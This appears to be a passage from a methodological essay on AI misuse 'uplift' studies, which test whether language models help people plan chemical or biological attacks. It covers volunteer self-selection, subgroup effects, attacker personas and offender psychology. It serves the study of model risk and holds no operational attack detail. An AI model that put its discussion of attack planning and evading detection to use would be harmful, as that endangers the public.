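The best evidence for the defence comes from Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), who reanalysed 27 pairs of survey experiments with more than 100,000 responses in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*. The original experiment in each pair used a nationally representative American sample, and the repeat used paid volunteers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Earlier work had found similar average effects in the two kinds of sample, and Coppock and colleagues wanted to know why. Everyone may have responded in much the same way, so that it made little difference who took part, or people may have responded differently but in ways unrelated to whether they had signed up for Mechanical Turk.

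Coppock and colleagues calculated each experiment's effect separately for 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race. Of 393 comparisons between an original experiment and its repeat, 59 showed a significant difference. That is about three times as many as expected by chance, so the samples were not perfectly interchangeable. But the two samples never gave significant effects in opposite directions. Within a single experiment, most groups' effects were close to the average, and the groups that responded most in the original were usually not the ones that responded most in the repeat. They concluded that people had mostly responded alike.

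Their evidence comes from experiments in which people read something online and then gave an opinion or made a choice. They caution that their subgroups were small and their categories coarse, and they reject the idea that any convenience sample is suitable for any treatment. A chatbot is a very different treatment because its help depends on what people ask, how long they keep asking and whether they notice its mistakes, whereas everyone in a survey experiment can read the same paragraph. In the Boston trial, participants' total use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. With such uneven use, participants are unlikely to have gained equally.

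Coppock and colleagues could compare graduates with graduates and conservatives with conservatives because both kinds of sample contained them. Either kind would contain few if any people planning a mass killing, so agreement between two samples of the general public is no evidence about attackers.

Basil argues in *Student Samples in Research* that students are a poor basis for describing a whole population but can be useful for testing a mechanism that does not vary between people. The success rate in the Boston trial describes that sample and should not be taken as an attacker's chance of success. Whether the difference between the trial's groups also holds for attackers depends on how the model helps. For example, good advice about a tenth attempt helps only people who try that many times.

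### What the Boston trial could detect

Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of access to models depended on nonverbal reasoning, previous biology experience or previous experience with language models. They planned these tests before learning which group each participant was in, but ran them only for cell culture because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. None of the three traits significantly modified the benefit.

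Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on reasoning (roughly the typical distance from the average) had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding. The advantage was similar in both groups, at 1.95 without models and 1.84 with them. We would expect this pattern if reasoning affects performance but not uplift, at least when uplift is measured in odds.

The table shows how much the models' effect on the odds of success changed with each standard deviation increase in a trait. A value of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 means people with more of the trait gained less.

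| Trait | Change in the models' effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 |
| Biology experience | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 |
| Experience with language models | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 |

All three intervals include 1, but they also include changes that would matter a great deal. Overall, access to models multiplied the odds of success in cell culture by about 1.8. If 0.57 were the true value for experience with language models, access would do almost nothing for people one standard deviation above the average (1.8 × 0.57 ≈ 1.0) and would roughly triple the odds for people one standard deviation below it (1.8 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 3.2). This pattern may well be noise, but the trial can't distinguish it from no pattern, so it has not shown that experience is irrelevant.

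Testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes many more people than estimating the overall effect. If a trait divides participants into two equal halves, each half's estimate uses only half the data, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their uncertainty. The margin of error for the difference is twice the margin for the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people. In cell culture, the overall estimate was 13.6 percentage points, with a margin of about 15 either way, so the margin for a difference between halves would be about 30. If models added 27 points for one half of the participants and nothing for the other, a trial of this size would probably miss the difference. It would be even less likely to detect the same difference for a type of participant that made up 5 per cent of the sample, or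 about eight people.

The participants were also too similar on some traits for a fair test of those traits' effects. The entry rules kept out people with much hands-on experience, and 84 per cent of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. The test for biology experience therefore mostly compared beginners with each other and can't show how much a trained biologist would gain. Participants averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, where the norm is 100. They took it at the end of the study, so this average probably leaves out most people who dropped out.

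Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed. This is weak evidence about whether the models help, because participants chose how much to use them and may have asked more questions when they were stuck.

The attendance figures suggest that models may help people more if they persist. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with models and 40 of 64 without. Subtracting these from the full counts leaves 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, of whom 2 of 13 succeeded with models and 2 of 12 without. So the whole benefit appeared among people who kept coming, much as in the invented example. The evidence is weak, because the group of 25 is very small and access to a model may have affected who stayed. Someone who stops coming is also unlikely to finish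 a task that takes weeks, whatever tools they have.

### Averages and rare successes

Safety researchers may need to know more than the average uplift among attackers, even if that average is estimated perfectly. Vaccaro and colleagues contrast the average improvement for typical users, the usual concern in research on helpful uses of AI, with the worst-case uplift for determined bad actors. If a single attack could kill thousands of people, a model that makes one attacker in fifty far more capable may be more dangerous than a model that helps all fifty a little.

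Average scores can hide a large improvement in a few plans. Suppose a model raises the score of one plan in 50 by five points on an eleven-point scale, from unworkable to workable, and leaves the other 49 unchanged. The mean rises by 0.1 points, far short of the full point that Gupta and colleagues required. A model that added one point to every plan could have met their standard even if all the plans remained unworkable.

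A yes-or-no outcome avoids this problem, but successes may be too rare to study. Suppose that an attempt at an attack succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time without a model and 0.3 per cent with one. The model would then raise the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts from 39 to 78 per cent (1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds). Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that a trial have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a difference, which here would require about 13,000 people in each group. Real attempts are not independent, since the same group may repeat the same mistake. This would lower both the 39 and 78 per cent figures, but the difference per attempt would be just as hard to detect.

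The upper limit of 2.62 from the Boston trial's pooled analysis applies to the average for people like its participants, and a small group among them could have gained much more. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

When researchers study the best performers instead of the average, comparing the share of each group that reaches a high standard is safer than comparing each group's best person, who may have been lucky or able to succeed without any help. The Boston trial compared shares in this way for its core sequence, but too few people reached that standard for a precise comparison.

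## Who volunteers for these studies, and who stays away?

Participants in Amazon's study had to receive an invitation, register, pass a screening and attend a session of several hours before they wrote a plan. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527, about 7.5 per cent of those invited, made it into the final sample. The people who remained at each stage may have differed from those who dropped out.

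| Stage | People remaining | Traits the stage could favour | What the researchers asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation | Over 7,000 | Ties to a university or to the specialists who helped recruit | Degree status, military and organisational affiliation |
| Registration | Over 2,000 | Curiosity about AI or weapons, willingness to give personal details | Experience with language models |
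| Screening | Not reported | A little relevant coursework, but not too much | Coursework in the field |
| Attendance and a usable plan | 527 | Free days, reliability | No measure reported |

The registration form also asked for age and citizenship. Gupta and colleagues report no measure of motives, personality or attitude to risk. They have answers only from people who registered, so they can't compare these people with the roughly 5,000 who did not. They tried to give each experimental group a similar mix of experience with language models, but this can't make the mix more like that of attackers.

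About three quarters of those who registered are missing from the final sample, and the paper gives no breakdown of how many failed the screening and how many dropped out for other reasons. Turning away a chemistry graduate follows from Amazon's definition of the actor class, but losing someone who couldn't spare six hours is self-selection.

A low rate of participation does not bias a result by itself. The gap between the average uplift of those who take part and that of everyone invited is:

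Gap = r × s × √((1 − p) ÷ p)

Here p is the share of invited people who take part, s is the standard deviation of uplift among everyone invited (how widely the benefit varies from person to person), and r is the correlation between taking part and benefiting. If everyone gains equally, s is zero and so is the gap, even if one person in a hundred takes part. When p is 0.075, the square root is about 3.5. Suppose s is 10 percentage points and people who would gain more are slightly keener to take part, so that r is 0.1. The study would then overstate the average uplift among those invited by about 3.5 points. If half of them had taken part, with the same r and s, the error would be one point.

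Researchers can't observe r or s directly, because nobody can do a task for the first time both with and without a model. But they can find out which traits are associated with volunteering and ask whether those traits are likely to be effect modifiers.

### What an advertisement does to the applicants

Psychologists have studied volunteers since at least 1975, when Rosenthal and Rosnow published *The Volunteer Subject*. The experiment most relevant to misuse research concerns the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which male students played prisoners and guards in a mock prison. The researchers had chosen the 24 most stable and mature of 75 applicants, but they stopped the planned two-week study after six days because guards were behaving sadistically. They concluded that a powerful situation can make ordinary people cruel.

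Those applicants had answered a newspaper advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life". Carnahan and McFarland, in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, asked whether the words "of prison life" had attracted an unusual group. In 2004 they placed advertisements in the newspapers of six universities in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering male students $70 a day for one to two weeks. Three newspapers carried the original wording, and the other three carried a version without "of prison life". Applicants filled in a personality questionnaire, but no prison study took place. The final version of the paper was published in 2007 as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*.

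Applicants for the prison study scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and social dominance (support for some groups ranking above others). They scored lower on empathy and altruism. The differences were small in absolute terms. The largest, for aggression, was 0.68 points on a five-point scale, and the prison applicants' averages mostly fell near the middle of the scales.

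A statistical model using all seven scores correctly classified 80 per cent of applicants by the advertisement they had answered. Guessing "ordinary" for everyone would have been right for 67 per cent, because 61 of the 91 applicants had answered the ordinary advertisement. The model misclassified 14 of the 30 prison applicants, so nearly half of them had profiles like those of ordinary volunteers.

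The mention of prison seems to have put many people off. The ordinary advertisement brought in 61 acceptable applications within two weeks. The prison advertisement brought in only 18 from its own three universities, which had similar total enrolment. To reach 30, Carnahan and McFarland had to run it at two of the other universities. Some of the difference in personality may therefore have arisen because gentler students stayed away, not because aggressive ones were especially eager.

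Carnahan and McFarland tested whether applicants might have described themselves in whatever way they thought would suit a prison study. They asked other students to fill in the questionnaire while imagining they were answering one of the advertisements. Scores did not differ between the two advertisements on any scale. This makes it less likely that applicants tailored their answers, although imagining an application is different from making one. The study also can't show that its applicants would have treated prisoners worse. Haney and Zimbardo, who ran the original Stanford experiment, published a critique. McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* that the experiment took too little account of who enters a situation and who selects them.

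Attracting aggressive people would have been a flaw for the Stanford researchers, who wanted to generalise to ordinary people, but in a misuse study it would bring the sample closer to the people being studied. An invitation that openly asks people to spend a day planning an attack might attract more aggressive and less empathetic volunteers than a vague one would. Carnahan and McFarland also cite earlier work in which thrill-seekers volunteered more than others for studies rated exciting, but not for unexciting ones. Still, if the invitation's effect were as small as in the prison study, the sample would remain much more like other students than like people who want to kill.

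### Generosity, money and careful thinking

If people volunteer for research out of kindness, volunteers may be especially poor stand-ins for attackers. Economists have tested whether kindness motivates volunteers because many of their experiments measure generosity, and unusually generous participants would distort the results.

*Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?* (Falk, Meier and Zehnder, 2011) uses records on 16,666 students at the University of Zurich. Every semester, each student had to decide whether to give 5 Swiss francs to one charitable fund, 7 to another, both or neither. Falk and colleagues could therefore measure generosity even among students who never joined an experiment. About 11 per cent of all the students had taken part in an economics experiment. In students' first donation decision, made before they could have joined any experiment, 75 per cent of both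 participants and non-participants gave something, and the average gifts in the two groups were 8.39 and 8.45 francs.

In a second study, Falk and colleagues compared students with other residents of Zurich in a trust game. One player could send money to another, the experimenter tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. The two groups sent similar amounts, but students returned significantly less. So the students who took part in experiments were about as generous as other students, and students in general seem, if anything, less generous than other residents.

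Schulz, Sunde and colleagues (2019), in *Selection into Experiments*, found that students who joined experiments were less altruistic than those who did not. They measured the traits of 1,722 first-year students at the University of St. Gallen, 75 per cent of two cohorts, during a compulsory economics course, and then recorded who joined later experiments. Participants also did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with a tempting but wrong first answer. There was little sign that participants differed in patience, overconfidence or willingness to take risks.

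The two studies may disagree about generosity because they measured it differently or because they sampled different universities. One looked at gifts of a few francs on a registration form, and the other used a classroom exercise in which the randomly chosen winners took home 94 francs on average. St. Gallen taught only business, economics, law and international affairs, while the Zurich sample included students from other fields, such as the arts. Neither study supports the idea that student volunteers are unusually kind.

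Payment has a clearer effect on how many people sign up than on what they are like. Abeler and Nosenzo (2014), in *Self-selection into laboratory experiments*, varied the recruitment email sent to first-year students. Sign-ups fell by two thirds when the email did not mention money, and an appeal to help research made no difference. In the laboratory, recruits were equally generous whichever email they had received. In a similar test by Schulz and colleagues, mentioning money raised participation by about half without changing the mix of people.

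Researchers who pay well can therefore expect more applicants, but probably not very different ones. A study's topic may affect who applies more than pay does, although the evidence for that comes from only 91 applicants and one topic.

### Screening, clearances and employees

Researchers also reject some of the people who apply. Carnahan and McFarland, who were trying to copy the Stanford screening, excluded 48 applicants, about a third of the total. These applicants had a personal or family history of mental illness or crime, or admitted to more than one act of theft, vandalism or fighting since the age of 13. The personality differences the study found were among people who had passed this screening.

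Misuse studies have similar filters. OpenAI required a criminal background check. In the Boston laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, could not complete the safety training, or would not follow the laboratory's safety and study rules. Participants also had to agree not to study the tasks at home. A responsible laboratory needs most of these rules, but they exclude people for traits that attackers are likely to have. Attackers would probably not apply in the first place, since someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a form that asks about citizenship and military service.

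Restricting a study to people with security clearances would let researchers use more realistic scenarios and share sensitive details, but it would further narrow the sample to people whom a government has investigated and decided to trust. Legal limits can also narrow the sample. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that drops its human comparison group because export rules would limit participants to "US persons" and require approvals taking 6 to 12 months for each technical area. Attackers, by contrast, may be of any nationality and work in any language.

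Employees are easier to vet and can start sooner, which helps explain why Los Alamos staff and Scale AI's own red team appear in earlier studies. But employees of the company that made the model may know its strengths and weaknesses better than outsiders do, which would tend to raise the measured uplift. They may also guess what the study is for and care about the result, since high uplift could delay a product they have worked on and no uplift could embarrass colleagues who have warned about it.

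Participants' effort can also distort the result. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report how they recruited a human comparison group, how long participants had and how they were motivated. They warn that a poorly motivated group sets an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous. Their advice concerns tests that compare people with a model working alone, but low effort can also inflate the result of an uplift study. An employee who fits the task in between meetings may give up quickly with only a search engine, yet hand in a decent plan by copying a model's answer. The measured uplift would then be larger than for someone who would have worked hard either way.

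Employee samples can still be useful. If a company's own experts, with every advantage in using the model, gain nothing from it on a task with plenty of room for improvement, outsiders probably won't gain much either. A large gain among the same experts is harder to interpret, because some of it may depend on skills that attackers lack.

### Attackers select themselves too

Attackers, like volunteers, are not a random sample of the population. People join plots because of a grievance or an ideology, or because a recruiter picks them. Carnahan and McFarland cite the psychologist Ervin Staub, who reported that young men disposed to cruelty often chose to join groups such as the Nazi SS. They also discuss Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where American soldiers abused prisoners in the early 2000s. The soldiers' company commander said that two of the ringleaders had asked to work in the part of the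 prison where the abuse took place because they had worked in corrections at home.

Other researchers give more weight to pressure and training. Carnahan and McFarland also cite the historian Christopher Browning, who described Nazi killers as "ordinary men", and a study of Brazilian police torturers that found no evidence of prior sadism or mental disorder. The people in these cases had a state behind them, so we can learn little from them about someone who plans a chemical attack alone. But the cases are a reason not to assume that every attacker has a distinctive personality that a questionnaire would detect.

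Volunteers and attackers have therefore both passed through a series of filters, and it matters where those filters differ. Some may favour the same people. An eight-week trial and a long plot both require plenty of free time, and a frank study advertisement may attract people with some of the same aggressive traits as those drawn to a violent group. Other filters work in opposite directions, since researchers want volunteers who follow the rules and trust the staff.

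### Which differences could change uplift?

Generosity, the trait that economists have studied most carefully, probably matters little for technical work. There is no obvious reason a model would help a selfish person keep cells alive more than it helps a generous one. Generosity could matter more when the task is to plan harm, because generous people may hold back, perhaps more in one group than in the other.

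The difference in cognitive reflection is more worrying. People who stop to question a tempting answer are likely to do better at most tasks, with or without AI. But they may also gain more from a model that sometimes gives fluent but mistaken advice, as the models in the Boston trial did. If volunteers are better than attackers at catching such mistakes, a study will overstate what attackers would gain. This advantage should shrink as models make fewer errors. Nobody seems to have measured cognitive reflection in an uplift study. The closest evidence is the Boston trial's test of nonverbal reasoning, which was too imprecise to settle the question.

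Experience with AI could also change uplift, since it affects what people ask and how much they trust the answers. A study of AI may attract people who already use chatbots every day. Some attackers may use them just as much, while others may avoid them. Gupta and colleagues asked about this experience when people registered, but they report uplift by type of weapon, not by familiarity with language models.

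Free time may matter most, because a model can save people time without enabling them to do anything new. In the Boston trial, which had an eight-week limit, people with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Some of the extra successes may have come from people who would have succeeded without a model if given ten or twelve weeks. An attacker with no deadline might work faster with a model but be little or no more likely to succeed eventually. But an attacker with a job and only a few free evenings a week might need the saved time more than a student on a summer break. Gupta and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They told graders that a real adversary might have weeks or months, and asked them not to mark a plan down merely for being brief. Graders could then allow for details that participants had no time to write down, but not for anything participants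 would have learned with more time.

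## Can people with no wish to do harm plan like those who have?

Students who wish nobody harm probably differ a great deal from attackers in what they are willing to consider, and somewhat in how hard they try. There is little reason to expect a student and an attacker with the same training to differ in how well they carry out a technical step. How much the lack of harmful intent matters in an uplift study therefore depends largely on the task.

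### Where intent should matter, and where it shouldn't

In the Los Alamos trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked people to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin, then checked for it with a laboratory instrument. Whether the bacteria produce it depends on how people handle them, whatever their intentions. An attacker with the same training who worked equally hard should get much the same result, and much the same help from a model.

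Secrecy could still make a difference. Someone hiding their purpose can't easily ask a colleague for advice, whereas the Los Alamos volunteers had help from specialists when they got stuck. A model might be more useful to a person who has nobody else to ask. But researchers can reproduce that situation with volunteers who mean no harm by withholding help.

Intent should matter far more when people choose an aim, conceal what they are doing or decide how many casualties to accept. The aim can also determine what counts as success. Romero-Severson and colleagues contrast a lone actor who wants to cause a public disturbance with one who wants to harm particular people. A study of the first case might record only whether participants finish the procedure, while a study of the second might measure how much of a harmless substitute they produce. The same volunteers using the same model could show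 uplift on one measure and none on the other.

Reluctance to think about harm can make a planning study understate or overstate how much a model helps. Suppose that 30 per cent of volunteers are reluctant, and that a model raises the share of workable plans among the others from 10 to 30 per cent. If the reluctant volunteers never write a workable plan, the study finds 7 per cent without the model and 21 per cent with it. The measured uplift is 14 points instead of 20, although the rate still triples. But reluctant volunteers who have the model might simply hand in its answer and do as well as everyone else who has it. The study would then find 7 per cent without the model and 30 per cent with it, an uplift of 23 points. To correct for reluctance, researchers would need to know what the reluctant volunteers did with the model.

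Vaccaro and colleagues argue that findings about helpful uses of AI do not readily apply to malicious ones, partly because malicious tasks involve hiding one's methods and exploiting weaknesses. They propose scoring a safe proxy task and the task of concern on the same set of features, 18 in their example, to measure how similar the two are. As an illustration, they compare designing a procedure for making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

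The scores in that illustration are hypothetical, but they show how a proxy can match the skill a task requires and still differ from it where intent matters. The two tasks differ by 0.2 or less on every feature of thinking, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk features, which include detectability and the potential scale of harm. Their overall similarity is still 0.78, which an equally hypothetical formula converts into an 88 per cent chance that the proxy is good enough. A single similarity score is therefore a poor guide here, and a researcher interested in concealment should look at the risk features separately.

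### Supplying a motive

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues tried to supply the missing intent with personas, which were written profiles of fictional attackers. Each was about one page long and described the attacker's life history, motives and path to radicalisation. For the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the persona was a lone "incel", or involuntary celibate, with $7,500 to spend. The researchers thought this ideology didn't fit nuclear weapons well, so for the nuclear scenario they used a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000.

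Participants wrote their plans in the first person and the future tense, with phrases such as "I will acquire". The researchers had already chosen the target, the weapon and the scale of the attack for them, including a goal of at least 100 casualties in all but the nuclear scenario.

Fixing the aims was sensible for a study of planning skill because it removed the decisions on which students and attackers would probably differ most. But the study therefore can't show whether a model changes those decisions, for example by steering someone towards a more ambitious or less practical plan. Participants also still had to work out how to avoid detection, which law-abiding people may rarely think about. Part of their score depended on this, since graders judged how likely security forces were to stop the plot at each stage.

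Payment could also substitute for a malicious actor's motivation, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest. They warn that money could attract people who approach the experiment in a skewed way, and say the amount should not be coercive or large enough to make participants feel indebted. They also expect most future participants to be college students, who they think are likely to be highly motivated already.

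The way a study pays participants matters as much as the amount. The Boston trial gave a bonus for completing the study, which rewards attendance. An attacker cares about the result, so a prize for success would match that motive more closely. But such a prize gives people little reason to work harder when success is unlikely. Suppose the prize is $1,000 and ten more hours of work would raise a participant's chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent. The extra work would add an average of $50 to the participant's earnings, or $5 an hour. Paying for each completed stage would give a steadier incentive, and would fit Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to divide a procedure into segments that people can attempt separately.

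If a model makes extra work more productive, a prize will give people with the model more reason to keep working than people without it. In the same example, ten hours with a model might raise the chance of success from 5 to 20 per cent, which would make the work worth $15 an hour. The prize would then increase the measured uplift. I think this is a reason to pay for success, because an attacker who badly wants a result also has more reason to keep working when a tool makes the work more likely to succeed.

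Paying participants can make them try harder, but it is unlikely to change what they are willing to consider. Someone who finds it repellent to think about casualties may still avoid doing so and do the rest of the task more carefully.

### How to tell whether participants adopted the role

Gupta and colleagues had staff check that each plan kept to the first person, but they do not report checking whether participants had taken on the attacker's point of view. People can write "I will" throughout a plan while still thinking like students doing an assignment.

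Watching volunteers more closely might not show whether they are thinking as a malicious actor would. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of role-play as a forecasting method, cites an experiment in which observers could not tell hypnotised people from people who were acting as if hypnotised. A convincing performance is therefore weak evidence of the state behind it. But if the performance and the real state produce the same behaviour, a researcher who cares only about behaviour may not need the real state.

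Even a minimal role can change people's judgement. Armstrong describes an experiment where participants made substantially different forecasts from the same data depending on whether they had the role of "cost analyst" or "market analyst". The order of the instructions also matters. In a study of a legal dispute, outcomes differed between 47 pairs who read their roles first and 47 pairs who read the facts of the case first, and Armstrong recommends giving the role first.

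He also suggests a check that researchers could adapt for an uplift study. They would ask some participants to act as they themselves would in the attacker's situation, and others to act as they think the attacker would. The more the results differ, the less confidence the researchers should have in them. If the uplift is similar under both instructions, how participants interpret the role probably matters little for that task.

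A stronger check would assign personas at random. Some participants might plan as an attacker who wants publicity, others as one who wants above all to avoid capture, and a third group without a persona. If readers who didn't know the assignments could match plans to personas, participants must have used the personas in their planning. A difference in uplift between the groups would be evidence that motive, or at least an imagined motive, is an effect modifier. Detecting that difference would take a large sample, and it still wouldn't show that anyone had thought like a real attacker.

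### Does role-play predict what real adversaries do?

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested how well role-play predicts real decisions. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real disputes, disguised where necessary, and compared three ways of predicting what the parties had decided. Some participants used their own judgement, others acted out the dispute in groups, and game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, also made predictions. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined five of these disputes with three new ones. A later study, *Role Thinking*, asked people to imagine how each party would see the situation, without acting it out.

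| Method | Green, six conflicts | Green, eight conflicts | *Role Thinking*, nine conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | Not given here | 28% | 28% |
| Unaided judgement by non-experts | 28% | 31% | Not tested |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% | Not tested |
| Imagining the parties' views | Not tested | Not tested | 33% for students, 31% for naval postgraduates |
| Acting out the conflict in groups | 64% | 62% | 60% |

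The percentages show how many predictions were correct. The three columns are not independent, because the studies share conflicts and some data. Still, students who acted out a dispute predicted correctly about twice as often as those who only thought about it, although they had none of the real parties' interests at stake. This suggests that people can reproduce decisions without sharing the motives behind them.

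The conflict closest to violence was a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over Euphrates water, when both countries had massed troops on their border. Nine of ten role-playing groups predicted the decision correctly, compared with 51 per cent of students using unaided judgement and the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Role-play was much less accurate for a protest by Dutch artists, with 29 per cent correct, but still more accurate than the game theorists, with 6 per cent.

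The eight conflicts were between governments, companies, unions and employees who dealt with each other openly. None involved someone planning an attack in secret, and Green gave participants a list of possible decisions. Armstrong expects role-play to work best when two parties interact, because people find it hard to think through a series of moves and countermoves alone.

Participants in Amazon's study read a profile and then planned without an opponent. This is closer to imagining another person's view than to acting out a conflict, and *Role Thinking* found that imagining another person's view was barely better than guessing. The comparison is inexact because writing in character is more active than imagining, and predicting a decision differs from planning one that someone else has already made. But the finding still weakens the case for relying on a written profile to reproduce an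 attacker's choices, especially about concealment, where a good plan has to anticipate how the police will respond.

Expert graders may not solve this problem. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts' forecasts were little better, and neither group did much better than guessing. More experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones. Amazon's graders instead estimated whether a plan would work, and they may be better at that. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates have not been checked against real outcomes, because nobody can allow the plans to go ahead.

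Armstrong concludes from limited evidence that the choice of role-players is not critical, though he recommends using people similar to those they portray where the cost is low. One of his examples is the Stanford prison study, in which students played the roles and researchers described the results as realistic. This is weak support, because a scene can seem realistic and still poorly predict what guards elsewhere would do.

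### Comparing violent offenders with other people

Researchers have occasionally tested people who set out to kill. *Outcome-oriented moral evaluation in terrorists* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2017) compared 66 imprisoned members of a Colombian paramilitary group with 66 men who had no criminal background. Courts had convicted all the paramilitaries of murder, with an average of 33 victims each. The two groups were similar in age and schooling and came from the same region.

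Participants read 24 short stories and rated what the main character did from 1 (totally forbidden) to 7 (totally permissible). In one story, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The researchers varied whether she believed the powder was sugar or poison, and which it actually was, so they could separate the effect of a bad intention from the effect of a bad outcome.

Non-offenders judged a failed attempt to harm someone more harshly than an accident that did harm. The paramilitaries did the reverse, giving more weight to the outcome than to the character's intention. They also reported more proactive aggression, which is deliberate and meant to get something they want, and were worse at recognising emotions.

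The groups did not differ significantly in reasoning, verbal intelligence or executive functions (abilities such as holding information in mind and suppressing a habitual response). But a randomly chosen paramilitary would have a more unusual moral score than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 91 per cent of the time. For reasoning and executive functions the figure was 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

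This is the pattern one would expect if violent people judge harm differently from others but bring the same abilities to a technical task. The study was large enough to rule out a big gap in verbal intelligence. The paramilitaries averaged 97.7 and the non-offenders 99.9. Judging from the published intervals, the true difference is probably between 5 points in the non-offenders' favour and 1 point in the paramilitaries'.

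But Baez and colleagues matched the groups on education, and both averaged about eight years of schooling. Their result suggests that violent offenders think about as well as other people with the same education, not as well as undergraduates. No one in the study planned anything either, and judging a story about poisoned coffee is very different from deciding how to hide a purchase.

The sample was also unusual. *Not the psychology of Joe average terrorist* (2017), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, points out that these men belonged to an organisation with uniforms, a command structure and wages, and that military training often sets out to change moral judgement. The post questions whether they reason like the jihadists who have carried out attacks in Europe. Training or years of violence may have produced their unusual pattern of judgement, in which case it would tell us little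 about people at the start of a plot. Imprisoned murderers with no paramilitary past judged the stories much as non-offenders did, so the pattern is not a general trait of people willing to kill. But there were only 13 of them, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Research on malevolent creativity, or original thinking used to cause harm, concerns something closer to planning. A plan's score can reflect both the ability to produce unusual ideas and the willingness to consider harmful ones. Before assigning participants to groups, researchers could give them an ordinary creativity exercise and another about a mild act of revenge. If uplift varied with scores on the revenge exercise among people with equal scores on the ordinary one, willingness would be a likely effect modifier. However, even the most willing students might be far less willing than an attacker.

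### Can pretence stand in for commitment?

Volunteers probably don't acquire an attacker's commitment by reading one page. A volunteer can stop thinking about the plan when a six-hour session ends, while an attacker may have organised their life around it. Commitment could affect how long people work and what punishment they will risk, and help them notice opportunities that a volunteer would never look for.

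Many tasks test only skill. When a study fixes the procedure and supplies the materials, a wish to do harm doesn't help a participant measure more accurately or correct a model's mistake. Volunteers who make a serious effort therefore seem able to stand in for malicious actors on these tasks. The case for using volunteers is much weaker when the task is to write an open-ended plan, and weakest for the parts of a plan that depend on concealment.

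The objection also assumes that attackers are ideologically committed, and some are not. Baez and colleagues report that most ex-combatants joined paramilitary groups for economic reasons and only about 13 per cent for ideological ones. When participants stand in for paid fighters, paying them would be less artificial than giving them a persona with a political grievance. This reasoning does not extend to lone actors whom nobody pays.

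Offenders who take part in psychological tests could also, in principle, attempt a harmless technical task, some with a chatbot and some without. This would directly test whether uplift differs between people who have committed serious violence and people who haven't. It would need more participants than the Colombian study had, because with 66 people in each population, half of them using the chatbot, and success rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error for the difference in uplift would be about 34 percentage points.

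### Limits on making people want harm

A researcher could try to make volunteers more like attackers by making them angrier or persuading them that a group of people deserves to suffer. The better this worked, the harder it would be to justify. Role-play can have lasting effects. Armstrong cites a study in which smokers who played patients in scenes with a "doctor" became emotional and were still smoking less long afterwards. That effect was beneficial, but playing a persona built around hatred could do lasting harm.

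Safety rules also limit realism. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that observers watch participants in the laboratory at all times, that studies be designed so no likely mistake can create a hazard, and that an ethics board review the study even where the law does not require it. Participants under constant observation can't practise concealment, and a large prize for success might tempt them to cut corners on safety.

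Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by imitating an attacker's circumstances instead of their wishes. Participants could work alone on a small budget and try to complete a harmless project without a second team noticing. The second team would provide the interaction that made role-play accurate in Green's experiments, and nobody would have to imagine hurting anyone. This exercise could measure whether a model helps people avoid detection, but not whether they would accept casualties. Volunteers' answers to that question would be hard to trust under any design.

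## Do attackers take more risks and persist longer than participants?

Attackers can keep working for longer than the uplift studies last, but experiments with convicted offenders do not show that people who break the law generally take more risks than students. Longer effort could increase uplift by giving people more time to use a model's help, or reduce it by giving people without a model more time to catch up.

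### Time, attempts and outside help

The studies set very different time limits. RAND's cells had seven weeks to plan an attack. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues gave everyone six hours, plus another four on a second day for people who went on to revise their plans with the model. In the Boston laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues held 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

The Boston participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. They had an equipped laboratory, free materials, and DNA sequencing results within 24 hours of sending in samples. But they could not study the tasks between sessions. To stop them from asking outsiders for help, the organisers blocked email and messaging and let them read discussion forums but not post questions. An attacker could study outside the laboratory but would have to pay for each failed attempt.

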